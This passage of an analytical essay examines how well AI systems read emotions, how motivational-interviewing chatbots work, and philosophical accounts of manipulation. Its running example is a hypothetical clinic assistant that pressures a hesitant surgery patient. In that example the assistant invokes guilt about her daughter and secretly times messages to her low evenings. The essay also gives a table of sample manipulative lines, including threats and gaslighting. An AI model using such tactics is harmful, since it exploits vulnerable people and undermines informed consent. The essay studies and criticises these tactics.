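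Dragut and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues, who argued in 2019 that facial movements alone are unreliable evidence of what someone feels in a social situation. The objection also applies to voices, since a flat tone can come from anger, tiredness or a bad phone line. If the objection is right, better cameras and microphones will not solve the problem, because the same expression or tone can accompany different feelings.

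Defenders of emotion recognition can reply that a conversation supplies context a face lacks, and the study gives this some support. The language model agreed with the participants 45 percent of the time, even though it had more emotions to choose from. It recognised happiness in 12 of 14 cases. But it missed calmness in 7 of 9 and attention in 7 of 8, and it often confused the emotion in a story with the emotion of the person telling it. One participant said he had been scared during an incident but found it a little funny once he knew everything was all right. Remarks like this tended to make the model classify the speaker's current mood as negative.

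Dragut and colleagues mention earlier research in which combining face, voice and text gave the best results. They report separate scores for their own two programs, so their study doesn't show whether adding a camera would improve on a good reading of the words. If a patient were concentrating on a consent form, the face program could label her angry and the language model could fail to detect her concentration.

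### Resistance that people conceal

The people in the robot study had no reason to hide how they felt. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots cope with people who do, by asking eight experienced counsellors to play difficult clients. Each counsellor talked with three Chinese chatbots, giving minimal answers, rejecting help or withholding the main problem, as their own clients had done. In interviews afterwards, they said the chatbots often recognised the surface emotion but missed a deeper one, such as a sense of unfairness, and sometimes took figures of speech literally.

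Yang and colleagues then ran a larger test of 17 systems, in which one language model played the difficult client and another marked the conversations. On "deep emotional understanding", which includes inferring unspoken meanings and needs, GPT-5.4 scored 2.92 out of 5, and no other system scored above 2.20. The seven systems built specifically for emotional support scored between 1.16 and 1.82.

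GPT-5.4 did better partly because it changed its approach. When a client rejected its opening question and asked for concrete help, it acknowledged the mismatch and gave specific advice. A system that corrects itself can make up for a poor first reading. But the clients were either played by counsellors or simulated, so none of them was hiding real reluctance.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has run games of deception with 16,000 participants, who had an incentive to withhold information if they thought they were talking to an AI. Gausen describes these games in her talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* and calls the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets, but she gives no scores. The institute has also run a guessing game in which models and humans try to infer a hidden personal fact from conversation. Its *What have we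 learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that models can make such inferences.

Games like these have an advantage over emotion tests because a secret has a definite right answer. Of the tests described here, they also come closest to measuring whether a model can find the cause of a feeling, since that cause is often a fact. Suppose the patient's sister was confused for weeks after an operation. An assistant that learned this would understand the patient's delay far better than one that had only labelled her anxious. It would still have to judge whether the sister's experience was the main reason for the delay. No study described here compared a model's explanation of a feeling with the person's own.

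Discovering a motive and using it to persuade may be separate skills. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set a task in which the persuader had to infer someone's beliefs and desires to change that person's behaviour. Humans scored 11 percent higher than OpenAI's o1-preview. Another version of the paper, by Cooper, Cibralic and colleagues, adds that o1 beat humans on a baseline task. Both models date from 2024, so the human lead may well have disappeared.

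### Languages and cultures

People also differ in how openly they express feelings, so Lv and colleagues wrote their items in English, to represent cultures where people tend to say what they mean, and in Chinese, to represent cultures where they leave more unsaid. All nine models, including the four from American companies, recognised hidden emotions better in Chinese.

This does not show that the models understand Chinese speakers better, because hints may have been lost in translation. Lv and colleagues call the English results "cross-lingual transfer", which suggests that the items were written in Chinese first. The ranking of the models' replies also depended on the language. Doubao came first in Chinese and fifth in English, so a clinic that chose an assistant based on tests in one language could find that it does worse in another.

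Language is a crude substitute for culture. In an English-speaking clinic, "I wouldn't want to be a nuisance" might be a refusal from one patient and a request for help from another with a different background. *PERSO* used only English posts from a single forum, and Yang and colleagues worked only in Chinese. To test cultural differences properly, researchers would have to ask people from several cultures what they had felt and compare their answers with the model's interpretations.

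### What a wrong reading does to the patient

Suppose the clinic sends the hip patient a third reminder, and she replies, "Is there anything else you'd like to tell me?" She is annoyed, but the assistant mistakes her restrained resistance for hurt, which is a common error. It concludes that she is frightened and tells her how safe modern anaesthetics are.

In the earlier calculation, which uses invented numbers, reassuring a patient who actually distrusts the clinic leaves her willingness 0.35 lower than offering time would have. The opposite mistake, offering time to a patient who is actually frightened, leaves it 0.25 lower than reassurance would have.

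The patient's willingness to have surgery matters mainly to the clinic, but misreading her feelings can deprive her of information. If she asks how long people stay confused after surgery and the assistant treats the question as a sign of fear, it may comfort her without telling her about the risk of delirium. She could then feel calmer and sign without the information that informed consent requires.

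The assistant could also infer a fear she doesn't have. She might tell a funny story about being terrified of the dentist's gas when she was nine. An assistant that mistakes this for how she feels now may keep bringing up a fear of anaesthetics, and so give her a new worry.

As a simple safeguard, the assistant can ask the patient, "It sounds as if you feel rushed. Is that right?" This takes one message and lets her correct the estimate before the assistant acts on it. But she might agree just to be polite, or prefer not to discuss her feelings with a booking system. An assistant rewarded for signatures also has little incentive to ask, because confirmation that she feels rushed would be a reason to wait.

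## The view that working with resistance can help people choose

After an assistant asks the hip patient whether she feels rushed, it has to decide how to respond to her answer. Many clinicians and health researchers would have the assistant work with her resistance rather than argue against it or drop the subject. They observe that fear can keep people from something they want. Each time the patient postpones an operation that she thinks would help, she does so out of fear. Ali, Mahmood and colleagues (2025) note in *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* that more than half of smokers are similarly ambivalent. These smokers know that smoking harms them, but they like its effects and spend little time thinking about it.

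Pressing someone who resists out of fear tends to provoke reactance, but if she is left alone, her decision is still driven by fear. On this view, she can weigh her fears and hopes better once she has put both into words for someone who takes them seriously. This kind of influence would let her make a choice that fear had prevented.

### Motivational interviewing

The best-known method for working with resistance is motivational interviewing, which dates from the 1980s. The psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick set it out in a standard textbook. The counsellor tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change instead of supplying them. Black and Helgason (2018) write in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* that the method requires the counsellor to treat the client as a partner, accept that the final decision is hers, and show compassion,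 which here means a commitment to her welfare and best interests.

Counsellors listen for *change talk*, which favours the change ("I'd love to walk to the shops again"), and *sustain talk*, which favours leaving things as they are ("I can manage with the stick"). They invite and dwell on change talk and try not to prompt sustain talk. When sustain talk comes anyway, they "roll with resistance", accepting the remark without arguing while keeping the subject open.

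Suppose the hip patient writes that the operation would probably help but everyone keeps rushing her. The assistant answers, "You don't want to be hurried, and you'd also like a hip that works." This is a *reflection*, a statement that restates what the client means. It covers both sides of her ambivalence but ends on the side that favours surgery, which encourages her to say more about that side. She replies that she used to walk to her allotment and now her daughter has to drive her.

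That is change talk. The assistant responds with a complex reflection, which adds something she has only implied: "You miss getting there on your own." A simple reflection would only restate what she said. She agrees, then asks, "But what if I don't wake up?" The assistant says that this is a frightening thought and asks whether she would like to know how often it happens or would rather talk to the anaesthetist. Asking permission before giving information is part of the method.

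Once she has read the figures, the assistant *affirms* what she has done well ("You've thought hard about this") and *summarises* what she has said on both sides. It tells her that it is up to her whether and when to have the operation, and ends with an *open question*, "Where does that leave you?"

Motivational interviewing by human counsellors reduced alcohol, tobacco and cannabis use more than no treatment did, according to a 2023 Cochrane review cited in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026). Most of the trials did not check how closely the counsellors followed the method, so nobody can say which part of it works.

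### How raters score a session

Raters usually score a session with one of two coding manuals. The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, covers the counsellor's side. Its main measures have thresholds for fair and good practice:

| Measure | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score, out of 5: cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score, out of 5: partnership and empathy | 3.5 | 4 |
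| Share of reflections that are complex | 40% | 50% |
| Reflections per question | 1 | 2 |

Raters also count the counsellor's remarks that fit the method, such as those emphasising the client's autonomy, and those that violate it, such as confronting her. The older Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) also covers the client, and measures change talk as a proportion of all her remarks for or against change.

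Counsellors score well on "softening sustain talk" when they don't dwell on the client's reasons against change. Few people would object to that when the change is quitting smoking. But if the hip patient writes that her neighbour was confused for weeks after the same operation, her remark counts as sustain talk even though it raises a real risk, and a counsellor could score highly by steering her away from it.

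### MIBot and CounselLLM

Ali and colleagues built MIBot, a chatbot for smokers, by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o a long prompt. Clinicians read its practice conversations and suggested changes. Early versions brought up smoking too soon, before building any rapport. A separate copy of the model checks each reply for possible harm, such as a suggestion to smoke, and has MIBot rewrite it if necessary.

The trial had 106 participants who smoked at least five cigarettes a day, most of whom had little confidence that they could quit. They talked with MIBot for about 19 minutes and rated themselves from 0 to 10 on three questions:

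| | Before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| How confident are you that you would succeed in quitting? | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| How important is it to you to quit? | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| How ready are you to quit now? | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

After a week, about 60 percent of the smokers were more confident that they could quit, and about 14 percent were less confident. The change in their readiness to quit was too small to distinguish from chance. This pattern fits the claim that the method restores choice, because the smokers felt more able to quit without feeling much more pressure to do so. They rated the chatbot's empathy at 42 out of 50, while nurses in an earlier study averaged 46.

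However, the trial had no control group, and it paid its participants, who may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Participants were also chosen for their low confidence, so some increase was likely at the next measurement whatever happened in between. Confidence predicts quitting, but an increase in confidence does not show that anyone smoked less.

Bak, Quan and colleagues (2025) did include a comparison in their study of diet, *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* They gave Llama 3, a small open model, instructions and sample dialogues from motivational interviewing, and called the result CounselLLM. About two dozen people who meant to eat better at some point, but not within the next month, talked with both CounselLLM and the plain model for up to ten minutes each, so every participant served as their own control.

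Immediately after both conversations, participants said they were more likely to change their diet, and the increase was significantly larger with CounselLLM. In the last third of the CounselLLM conversations, they made 19 statements committing themselves to change and none against it. With the plain model, they made 20 statements against change. One participant found it uncomfortable when CounselLLM asked how a sugar habit fitted the kind of person they wanted to be, but said the question made them take the problem more seriously.

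Neither conversation measurably changed what people knew about healthy eating or how they saw its benefits, risks and obstacles. Bak and colleagues explain that ambivalent people already know the facts and need help connecting them with their values. That is plausible for healthy eating, but the same result would be worrying in a patient considering surgery, because she would have become more willing to consent without understanding the operation any better. The study also measured intentions immediately after the conversation and did not track what people ate afterwards.

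### Inferring how ready a client is

Motivational interviewing requires a counsellor to judge how ready a client is to change, because a plan offered too early can put her off. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *CAMI*, describe a system that makes this judgement explicitly by first classifying the client as not seriously considering change, weighing it up, or committed to it. The system then looks for a topic that motivates her, using a tree that branches from five broad areas (health, money, relationships, law and education) into 59 narrow ones. If she responds well to a topic, it moves to a narrower one; otherwise, it switches topics or goes back up a level. Finally, it selects one or two counselling strategies, drafts several replies and picks the most coherent.

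CAMI ran on GPT-4o, which also played the clients. CAMI identified the client's stage correctly 93 percent of the time and motivated 53 percent of clients to change, compared with about 32 percent for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. Real people would probably be harder to read than clients played by the same model and given stages from the theory that CAMI uses. Experts who reviewed some of the conversations thought CAMI asked too many questions and dwelt too much on the good side of the client's problem behaviour.

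In a follow-up paper, *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write down a client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust before another model replies. Three experts checked its inferences in 60 contexts and gave a more cautious estimate of accuracy, ranging from 72 percent for emotions to 81 percent for intentions.

CAMI's search for a motivating topic is useful to someone who has lost sight of why she wanted to change. The same search could also reveal that the hip patient responds most strongly to talk of her daughter. A system designed only to get her to agree would then have found the guilt that version B uses.

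### The 2026 competence benchmark

Jha and colleagues tested whether language models can meet the standards set for human counsellors. They took 34 recorded sessions from an addiction clinic in southern India and replaced the psychiatrist's lines with lines from three models. Trained raters then scored all the versions with MITI. The three models had done best of ten in an earlier round, where all ten scored fair or good on the technical and relational scales.

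All three models reached the "good" threshold on every main measure. At least 96 percent of their reflections were complex, compared with 39 percent of the psychiatrist's. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in 7. In a separate test with written practice sessions, two other psychiatrists tried to tell the models' lines from a human's and were right 56 percent of the time. They knew that two-thirds of the sessions came from AI, so answering "AI" every time would have given them a better score.

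Jha and colleagues warn that the scoring may overstate the models' skill. Sometimes "yeah" is the most natural and helpful answer, but it earns no credit, while a complex reflection always does. The psychiatrist's typical turn had 7 words, and the models' had between 27 and 46. The patients' lines also stayed the same whatever the model wrote, so no patient could object, lose interest or leave. The benchmark shows that models can write responses that score well under the manual, but it does not test whether patients would benefit.

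### Training against giving in and against confrontation

Rolling with resistance can fail in two ways, because a counsellor can push too hard or give up on the goal. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, score each reply from 0 to 3 on *goal persistence*, which is whether it keeps the possibility of change open, and on *relational attunement*, which is whether it respects the client's position. A score of 2 or more counts as high. If the hip patient writes, "Maybe I should just manage with the stick", the four combinations might look like this:

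| | High goal persistence | Low goal persistence |
|---|---|---|
| High attunement | *Rolling with resistance*: "You can get by with the stick, and you're not sure that's enough. What would help you decide?" | *Giving in*: "You get by with the stick and you'd rather leave it there. That's fine, let's forget the operation." |
| Low attunement | *Confrontation*: "You can't put this off for ever. That hip will only get worse." | *Collapse*: "I'm sure everything will be fine." |

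Chen and colleagues asked whether training a model to avoid one failure pushes it into the other. They collected 452 moments from counselling transcripts in which a client argued against change, and trained three small open models on pairs of replies, one good and one failed. For each pair, the training tries to reduce

−log σ(*β*(*g* − *f*))

where *g* is the logarithm of how many times likelier the good reply has become since training began, *f* is the same for the failed reply, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The value falls as the good reply gains on the failed one. A smaller *β* lets the model move further from its starting point.

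Another language model then compared each new version with the original on 142 moments not used in training. The table shows how often it rated the new version of one model, Qwen3-8B, better than the original, with ties counted as half. A score of 50 percent means no difference.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Better at keeping the goal alive | Better at respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against giving in | 52% | 53% |
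| Trained against confrontation | 40% | 61% |
| Trained against both | 42% | 58% |
| Not trained, but told to roll with resistance | 45% | 81% |

Training against giving in changed almost nothing and did not make the model confrontational, probably because the three models rarely gave in to begin with. They gave in in only 3 to 9 percent of their own replies, and were confrontational in 24 to 60 percent. The experiment therefore can't show what would happen to a model that often gives in.

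Training against confrontation weakened persistence in all three models, but only two became more respectful. With *β* at 0.05 instead of 0.5, Qwen3-8B's persistence score fell from 40 to 26 percent and its autonomy score rose from 61 to 73 percent.

In one example, a client says that he doesn't drink beers quickly and has only five or six over an evening. The original model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about that. The trained model replies that he makes a good point and that how he drinks matters, rather than the total. This reply is more pleasant but omits a correct warning. Similarly, a clinic's assistant trained only to avoid friction might agree with a patient's mistake about anaesthetics.

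The last row of the table suggests that the trade-off is avoidable, since a one-sentence instruction raised respect for autonomy far more than training did, with no statistically significant loss of persistence. But the measurements are rough. Three people with counselling training scored a sample of the replies, and their persistence scores agreed little more than they would have by chance. One of them gave high persistence scores to replies that were merely pushy.

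### Whose goal is it?

Chen and colleagues add a condition that matters more than their scores. They write that persistence is legitimate in motivational interviewing because the client chose the goal, and they do not assume that their results apply where a system imposes one. A smoker who comes to a clinic for help with quitting has chosen the goal, but the hip patient has agreed only that the operation would probably help. The clinic's goal is to get her signature, while her own might be to walk without pain or to stop having to think about surgery.

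The method has also been debated for organ donation, where this gap is widest. Black and Forsberg (2014) asked whether it would be ethical to use motivational interviewing to increase family consent to donation after a relative's death. The family is grieving, the hospital wants consent, and the person who benefits most is a stranger waiting for an organ.

Black and Forsberg worry that a counsellor could change a family's decision by dwelling on every remark in favour of donation and passing over the doubts, even if the favoured remarks don't reflect what the family cares about most. The family could then agree without having properly considered good reasons to refuse. Black and Helgason restate this worry.

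Defenders of the method have two replies. Miller and Rollnick give the first, which is that the method can work only if the change fits the client's own goals or values. On this view, a family deeply opposed to donation would still refuse. Black and Helgason accept that the method often fails, as this theory predicts, but point out that it may still have manipulated other people. To find out, a researcher would have to know what people valued before the conversation, and this is usually unknown.

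The second reply is that compassion is part of the method's definition. Someone who uses its techniques on a grieving family mainly to obtain organs is not pursuing the family's welfare, and so is not practising motivational interviewing. This reply defends the method's reputation more than it protects the family, because reflections and selective attention may work just as well without compassion, and a developer can put the techniques into a prompt and leave compassion out. The compassion requirement is useful only if someone checks the assistant's objective and whom it benefits.

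Steering someone's choice is not necessarily wrong. According to *Empathy, social media, and directed altruistic living organ donation*, Black and Forsberg divide the charge of manipulation into a descriptive claim, that one person induces another to do something, and an evaluative claim, that doing so is wrong. A defender can accept the first claim but reject the second when the person is induced to do what they already want to do. *Understanding Why Parents Say Yes or No to Organ Donation* applies a similar idea to parents whose child has died, and predicts that support will help most when they favour donation but have met obstacles or have serious concerns.

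### Helping without favouring an outcome

A counsellor can also use the method without taking sides, by exploring the reasons for and against a change equally. Practitioners call this *equipoise*. Zuckoff and Dew, in *Research on MI in Equipoise*, studied it with people considering living organ donation, because donors who are still ambivalent before surgery tend to have worse physical outcomes. The aim is to help potential donors resolve their ambivalence, whichever way they decide.

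Black and Helgason consider the same choice for dying patients who hesitate to tell their families. Families who have time to prepare cope better with the death, but some patients have good reasons to keep silent. All else being equal, Black and Helgason prefer the neutral form, but they conclude that steering towards disclosure may be permissible because neutrality takes even more skill than the ordinary method, which many counsellors need years to master. Counsellors would have to be open about their aims and methods and obtain the patient's consent, though Black and Helgason are not certain that consent would excuse manipulation.

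This excuse is weaker for an AI system. Jha and colleagues' models met the standards for human counsellors with only a detailed prompt, and a clinic could test thoroughly whether its assistant gives both sides equal attention before any patient uses it. A better argument for steering is that neutrality may leave people stuck. Black and Helgason cite Miller and a colleague, who expect that exploring both sides equally with ambivalent people would hinder change. That is a real loss for a smoker who wants to quit, but it may only mean that a patient whose operation can wait takes longer to decide.

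### Versions A, B and C

A counsellor who holds this view would approve of version A, because the assistant is truthful and does not hurry the patient. Its unprompted warning about delirium may put her off. The MITI measures give no credit for such a warning, but informed consent requires it, so a clinic that uses the method still needs the ordinary consent rules.

The same counsellor would reject version B, because the assistant, not the patient, brings up the burden on the patient's daughter. On Chen and colleagues' scale, replies that moralise or shame get the lowest mark for attunement. The case would be harder if the patient had written, "I hate that she uses up her holidays on me." That would be the patient's own reason, and a counsellor could fairly reflect it back once. But an assistant that kept returning to that reason because it worked would be doing what version B does.

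Version C also fails, because the assistant does nothing to help the patient with her ambivalence and picks an evening when she is tired and lonely. Yet a rater reading the transcript would find only a friendly line and a form, with no argument, warning or reproach. The problem is the assistant's reason for writing that evening, which is not in the transcript and which the patient cannot know.

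## The view that hidden influence on feelings is manipulation

On one influential view, version C is manipulation because the assistant conceals its reason for writing that evening. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. A manipulator usually finds a weak point, such as tiredness, guilt or a common error of judgement, and uses it to steer the person towards the manipulator's ends.

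### What has to be hidden

In a shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), the same three scholars call an influence hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. It counts as manipulation only if someone intends to hide it, since everyone is subject to influences they never notice. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness and tailor their approach to one person. Neither is necessary, but tailoring makes manipulation more effective and so more worrying.

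The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that people can rely on reasonable assumptions. Smokers can easily guess that health officials want to frighten and disgust them out of smoking. If the alcohol lobby had paid the officials to drive people from smoking to drinking, the same pictures would be a hidden influence. A patient likewise assumes that a clinic's messages follow its calendar, and version C works only while she believes that.

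It is hard to find out whether an attempt worked on a particular person, so Susser and colleagues mostly judge practices. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about detecting when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Susser and colleagues write that using such detection to time advertisements would be manipulative "beyond any doubt", though Facebook denied doing so. They are more lenient about Uber's messages urging drivers to stay on the road, because drivers could see what the company was doing. They would worry about manipulation if Uber secretly timed the messages to the days when a driver's bills were due. Version C does much the same by timing its messages to the evenings when a patient feels low.

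On this account, hidden influence is wrong because it undermines autonomy. An autonomous person can deliberate competently and endorse her choice for her own reasons. Hidden steering interferes with both, even if she would have made the same choice anyway. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might do it better.

Critics doubt that manipulation necessarily reduces autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues that a manipulator's target can remain fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. The philosopher Sarah Buss notes that manipulation normally leaves the person to make her own choice. Part of this dispute is about what "autonomy" means. The patient in version C keeps her general ability to run her life, and a test of that ability might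 find no damage. But she loses control over one decision, because she cannot allow for a pressure she doesn't know about.

### Bypassing or weakening reason

A related view holds that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to a person's reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the claim that manipulation bypasses reason covers very few cases if taken literally. Subliminal advertising would qualify if it worked as people imagine, but nagging and guilt trips would not, because they give the target something to think about.

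Some philosophers therefore hold that manipulation makes reasoning worse rather than bypassing it. According to Massimo Renzo, a manipulator exploits a person's ability to act for reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. On this view, Version B could wrong the patient even if surgery is right for her, because she would agree out of guilt and not for the sake of her hip. But it is hard to say which reasons count, since her daughter's lost holidays may be a fair moral reason for the operation even if they are a poor medical one.

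Susser and colleagues disagree with this view, writing that the issue is "not rationality but awareness". They give the example of a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends parade martinis in front of him, they make his decision worse, but they have not manipulated him, because he knows what they are doing and can take it into account. Other friends, who know that he worries about his weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He stays sober and agrees that this is the better choice, but Susser and colleagues still consider him manipulated because he is unaware of his friends' influence.

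Researchers who test language models tend to combine the two views. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour, defines manipulation as covert influence that interferes with, overrides or bypasses rational deliberation. The emotional tactics it covers include false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) looks for hidden intent, exploited weaknesses and personal targeting, but does not require all three. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation only as "often" covert. These looser definitions include some cases that Susser and colleagues would exclude.

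### A framework for AI systems

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, turned these ideas into a framework for developers. Most of them worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Susser was a co-author. They divide persuasive output into two kinds:

- *Rational persuasion* is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving her relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.
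- *Manipulation* is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the independence or quality of her decision-making.

One definition starts from Susser's account but mentions neither secrecy nor intent. This makes it easier to apply to software, because a tester can look for exploited biases in a conversation without establishing what anyone meant to hide.

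The framework also separates outcome harm from process harm, which is damage to a person's autonomy or to the soundness of her thinking. Only manipulation causes process harm, but rational persuasion can still cause outcome harm. Good arguments for a healthier diet might lead someone into an eating disorder. A patient could hear an accurate account of the risks, choose surgery and suffer weeks of delirium, and nobody would have wronged her in persuading her. However, El-Sayed and colleagues count even accurate arguments as manipulation in disguise if they use jargon that the listener cannot follow.

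They focus on process harm partly because outcomes vary widely between people. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight, and a developer cannot foresee every case. Manipulation also makes bad outcomes more likely, because it leaves people less able to choose what suits them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) applies the division in experiments. It measures how often a model uses manipulative cues (propensity) separately from how much people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking with it (efficacy). Efficacy is not the same as outcome harm, since a patient may change her mind for the better.

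### The mechanisms that use emotion

El-Sayed and colleagues sort the features that make a model persuasive into six mechanisms and rank the mechanisms by their risk of process harm. Deception and what they call "manipulative strategies" rank highest. Building trust and rapport, seeming human, and changing how choices appear rank in the middle, and personalisation ranks lowest. The table covers the features that affect feelings most directly, with invented clinical examples.

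| Feature | How it works | What the assistant might do | Risk of its mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and mirroring | People agree more readily with someone they like, and enjoy talking with a system that copies their emotions. | "You're being so brave. I'd be nervous too." | Middle |
| Relational statements | Claims of empathy or closeness encourage the user to treat the system as a social partner. | "I've missed our chats." | Middle |
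| Simulated feeling | The system displays an emotion, which can arouse emotion in the user. | "I was so sad when you cancelled." | Middle |
| Adapting to sentiment | The system detects the user's mood and adjusts what it says. | It writes more gently on a bad day. | Lowest |
| Adapting to personality | The system finds a lasting trait, such as a tendency to worry, and uses it. | It sends alarming messages only to anxious patients. | Lowest |
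| Guilt | The user complies to escape the feeling, or to avoid feeling it later. | "Your daughter has given up her holidays for you." | Highest |
| Fearmongering | The system invents or exaggerates a danger, or presents a rare event as a trend. | "People who wait end up in wheelchairs." | Highest |
| Gaslighting | The system makes the user doubt her grasp of reality. | "Nobody has rushed you. You're imagining it." | Highest |
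| Social pressure | The system suggests that other people would disapprove of her choice. | "Your family will think you're being selfish." | Highest |
| Threats | The system threatens a loss, such as ending the conversation. | "If you cancel again, I'll stop replying." | Highest |
| Illusions of reward | The system promises a result that it cannot guarantee. | "You'll be dancing by Christmas." | Highest |

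Personalisation ranks lowest because fitting a sound argument to someone's concerns does them no harm, and may even be part of reasoning with them properly. An assistant can explain the anaesthetic to a patient who fears it, for instance. But version C is little more than a friendly line and an adjustment to the patient's mood, so someone who looked up each part in the ranking would underestimate its risk. El-Sayed and colleagues allow for this by noting that the risk probably depends on how features combine, and that personalisation makes manipulative tactics more effective. Fearmongering, for example, may work better on someone the system has identified as anxious.

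They also admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. A tester who gave the whole conversation a single verdict would miss this, so the tester has to judge each remark separately.

### Why emotional AI seems a special danger

People have always played on one another's feelings, but Kuss and Leenes (2020) argued early on, in *The Ghost in the Machine*, that conversational AI would change the scale and balance of this influence. Their main example was Duplex, a Google system that telephoned restaurants and hairdressers in a human-sounding voice that even said "hmmm". Google had not disclosed exactly what data Duplex processed, so Kuss and Leenes looked at patents to see where the technology might go. An Amazon patent described a voice assistant that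 would detect emotion or illness in a user's speech and offer to order medicine. It also covered advertisements matched to the user's mood.

Kuss and Leenes worried first about unequal knowledge. Someone who hears a human voice expects human abilities. She does not suspect that the caller is comparing her words and tone with a large store of data, so she has no reason to guard what she says. The AI system also learns from its conversations with everyone else, while a salesman has mainly his own experience. Susser and colleagues add that patterns across a population can reveal weaknesses that a person cannot see in herself.

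Models still often misread feelings, as the tests described earlier showed, but the imbalance does not depend on reading them well. A clinic's records might show that patients sign more readily after 9 p.m. An assistant could act on that pattern without identifying what a patient was feeling, and the patient would know nothing about it.

The system can also adapt while the person is talking, which Kuss and Leenes call "conversational engineering". Unlike a billboard, an assistant can choose when to appeal to someone, watch the response and try something else. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that long conversations allow influence in steps too small to notice.

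A human manipulator can reach only a limited number of people, but one assistant can talk with millions. El-Sayed and colleagues note that nobody reviews most of these conversations and conclude that developers should take precautions in advance. Logs could in principle make an assistant easier to audit than a doctor who sees patients in private, but they would have to record the assistant's reasons for sending each message as well as its words.

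The assistant may also seem to care. The legal scholar Ian Kerr, cited by Kuss and Leenes, warned that people mistake online assistants for neutral or even loyal helpers and overlook the commercial interests behind them. *Feeling Machines* (2025) argues that simulated empathy can make helpful companionship harder to distinguish from exploitation, particularly when the operator has something to sell. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) predicts that future systems could seem more empathetic than almost any human and warns that loneliness can make people easier to manipulate.

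El-Sayed and colleagues go further and say that AI systems cannot have feelings, so any show of warmth risks deceiving the user. Philosophers dispute whether that is true of every possible system. The worry about loyalty doesn't depend on it, because even an assistant that felt real affection for the patient might have been built to collect signatures.

Kuss and Leenes borrow their definition of manipulation from the philosopher Anne Barnhill rather than defining it as hidden influence. In Barnhill's definition, a manipulator makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, typically against that person's interest. If an assistant secretly steered a patient into an operation that was good for her, this might not count as manipulation under Barnhill's definition, but it would under Susser's.

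### Open guilt trips, unnoticed kindness and useful fear

Barnhill also gives a well-known counterexample to the hidden-influence view. A blatant guilt trip is manipulative even though the target sees exactly what is happening. Nagging and peer pressure raise the same problem. For example, a teenager who begs for a new phone every evening hides neither the method nor the aim.

Susser and colleagues reply that many open guilt trips are failed attempts at hidden ones, which is why people call the guilt-tripper manipulative. They also argue that a person who knows about the pressure either cannot resist it and has been coerced, or can resist it and has acted on bad reasons. Neither reply covers every case. The teenager never tried to hide anything, and much pressure can be resisted but does more than offer a bad reason. A parent who gives in on the tenth evening may have heard no new reason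 and simply be worn out.

Other defenders say that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, or at least deniable, but the teenager's intention is obvious too. The view that manipulation weakens reasoning explains this case better, because guilt can distort a person's judgement even while she resents it. El-Sayed and colleagues cover such cases by using the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason without the person's awareness and influence that counters reason by arousing emotions she is fully aware of.

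The hidden-influence view can also condemn too much. Suppose a nurse sees a patient's hands shaking, lowers her voice and says, "There's no hurry." The patient relaxes without noticing why and asks a question she had been too nervous to ask. The nurse influenced the patient's feelings deliberately and without announcing it, yet few people would say she wronged the patient. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen does count calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means as manipulation, but he concludes that manipulation is not typically bad.

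Susser and colleagues can answer that the nurse hid nothing in the relevant sense. Patients expect nurses to be kind when they are frightened, and this patient would not feel tricked if the nurse explained herself afterwards. The nurse also eased the patient's fear instead of exploiting it. This is a good reply, but it means that whether an influence is manipulative depends on what patients can reasonably expect, and few of them have settled expectations of a clinic's AI assistant. If the assistant wrote "There's no hurry" because those words had led more patients to sign, the patient might well feel tricked if they found out.

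A different objection applies to any view that sets emotion against reason. Fear can draw attention to a real risk, and dread of delirium may show the patient how much she values a clear mind. An assistant that kept all emotion out of the conversation could make her reasoning worse. El-Sayed and colleagues accept this, writing that rational thought takes account of relevant emotional information. So do Susser and colleagues, who describe autonomous people as deliberating partly on the basis of their emotions.

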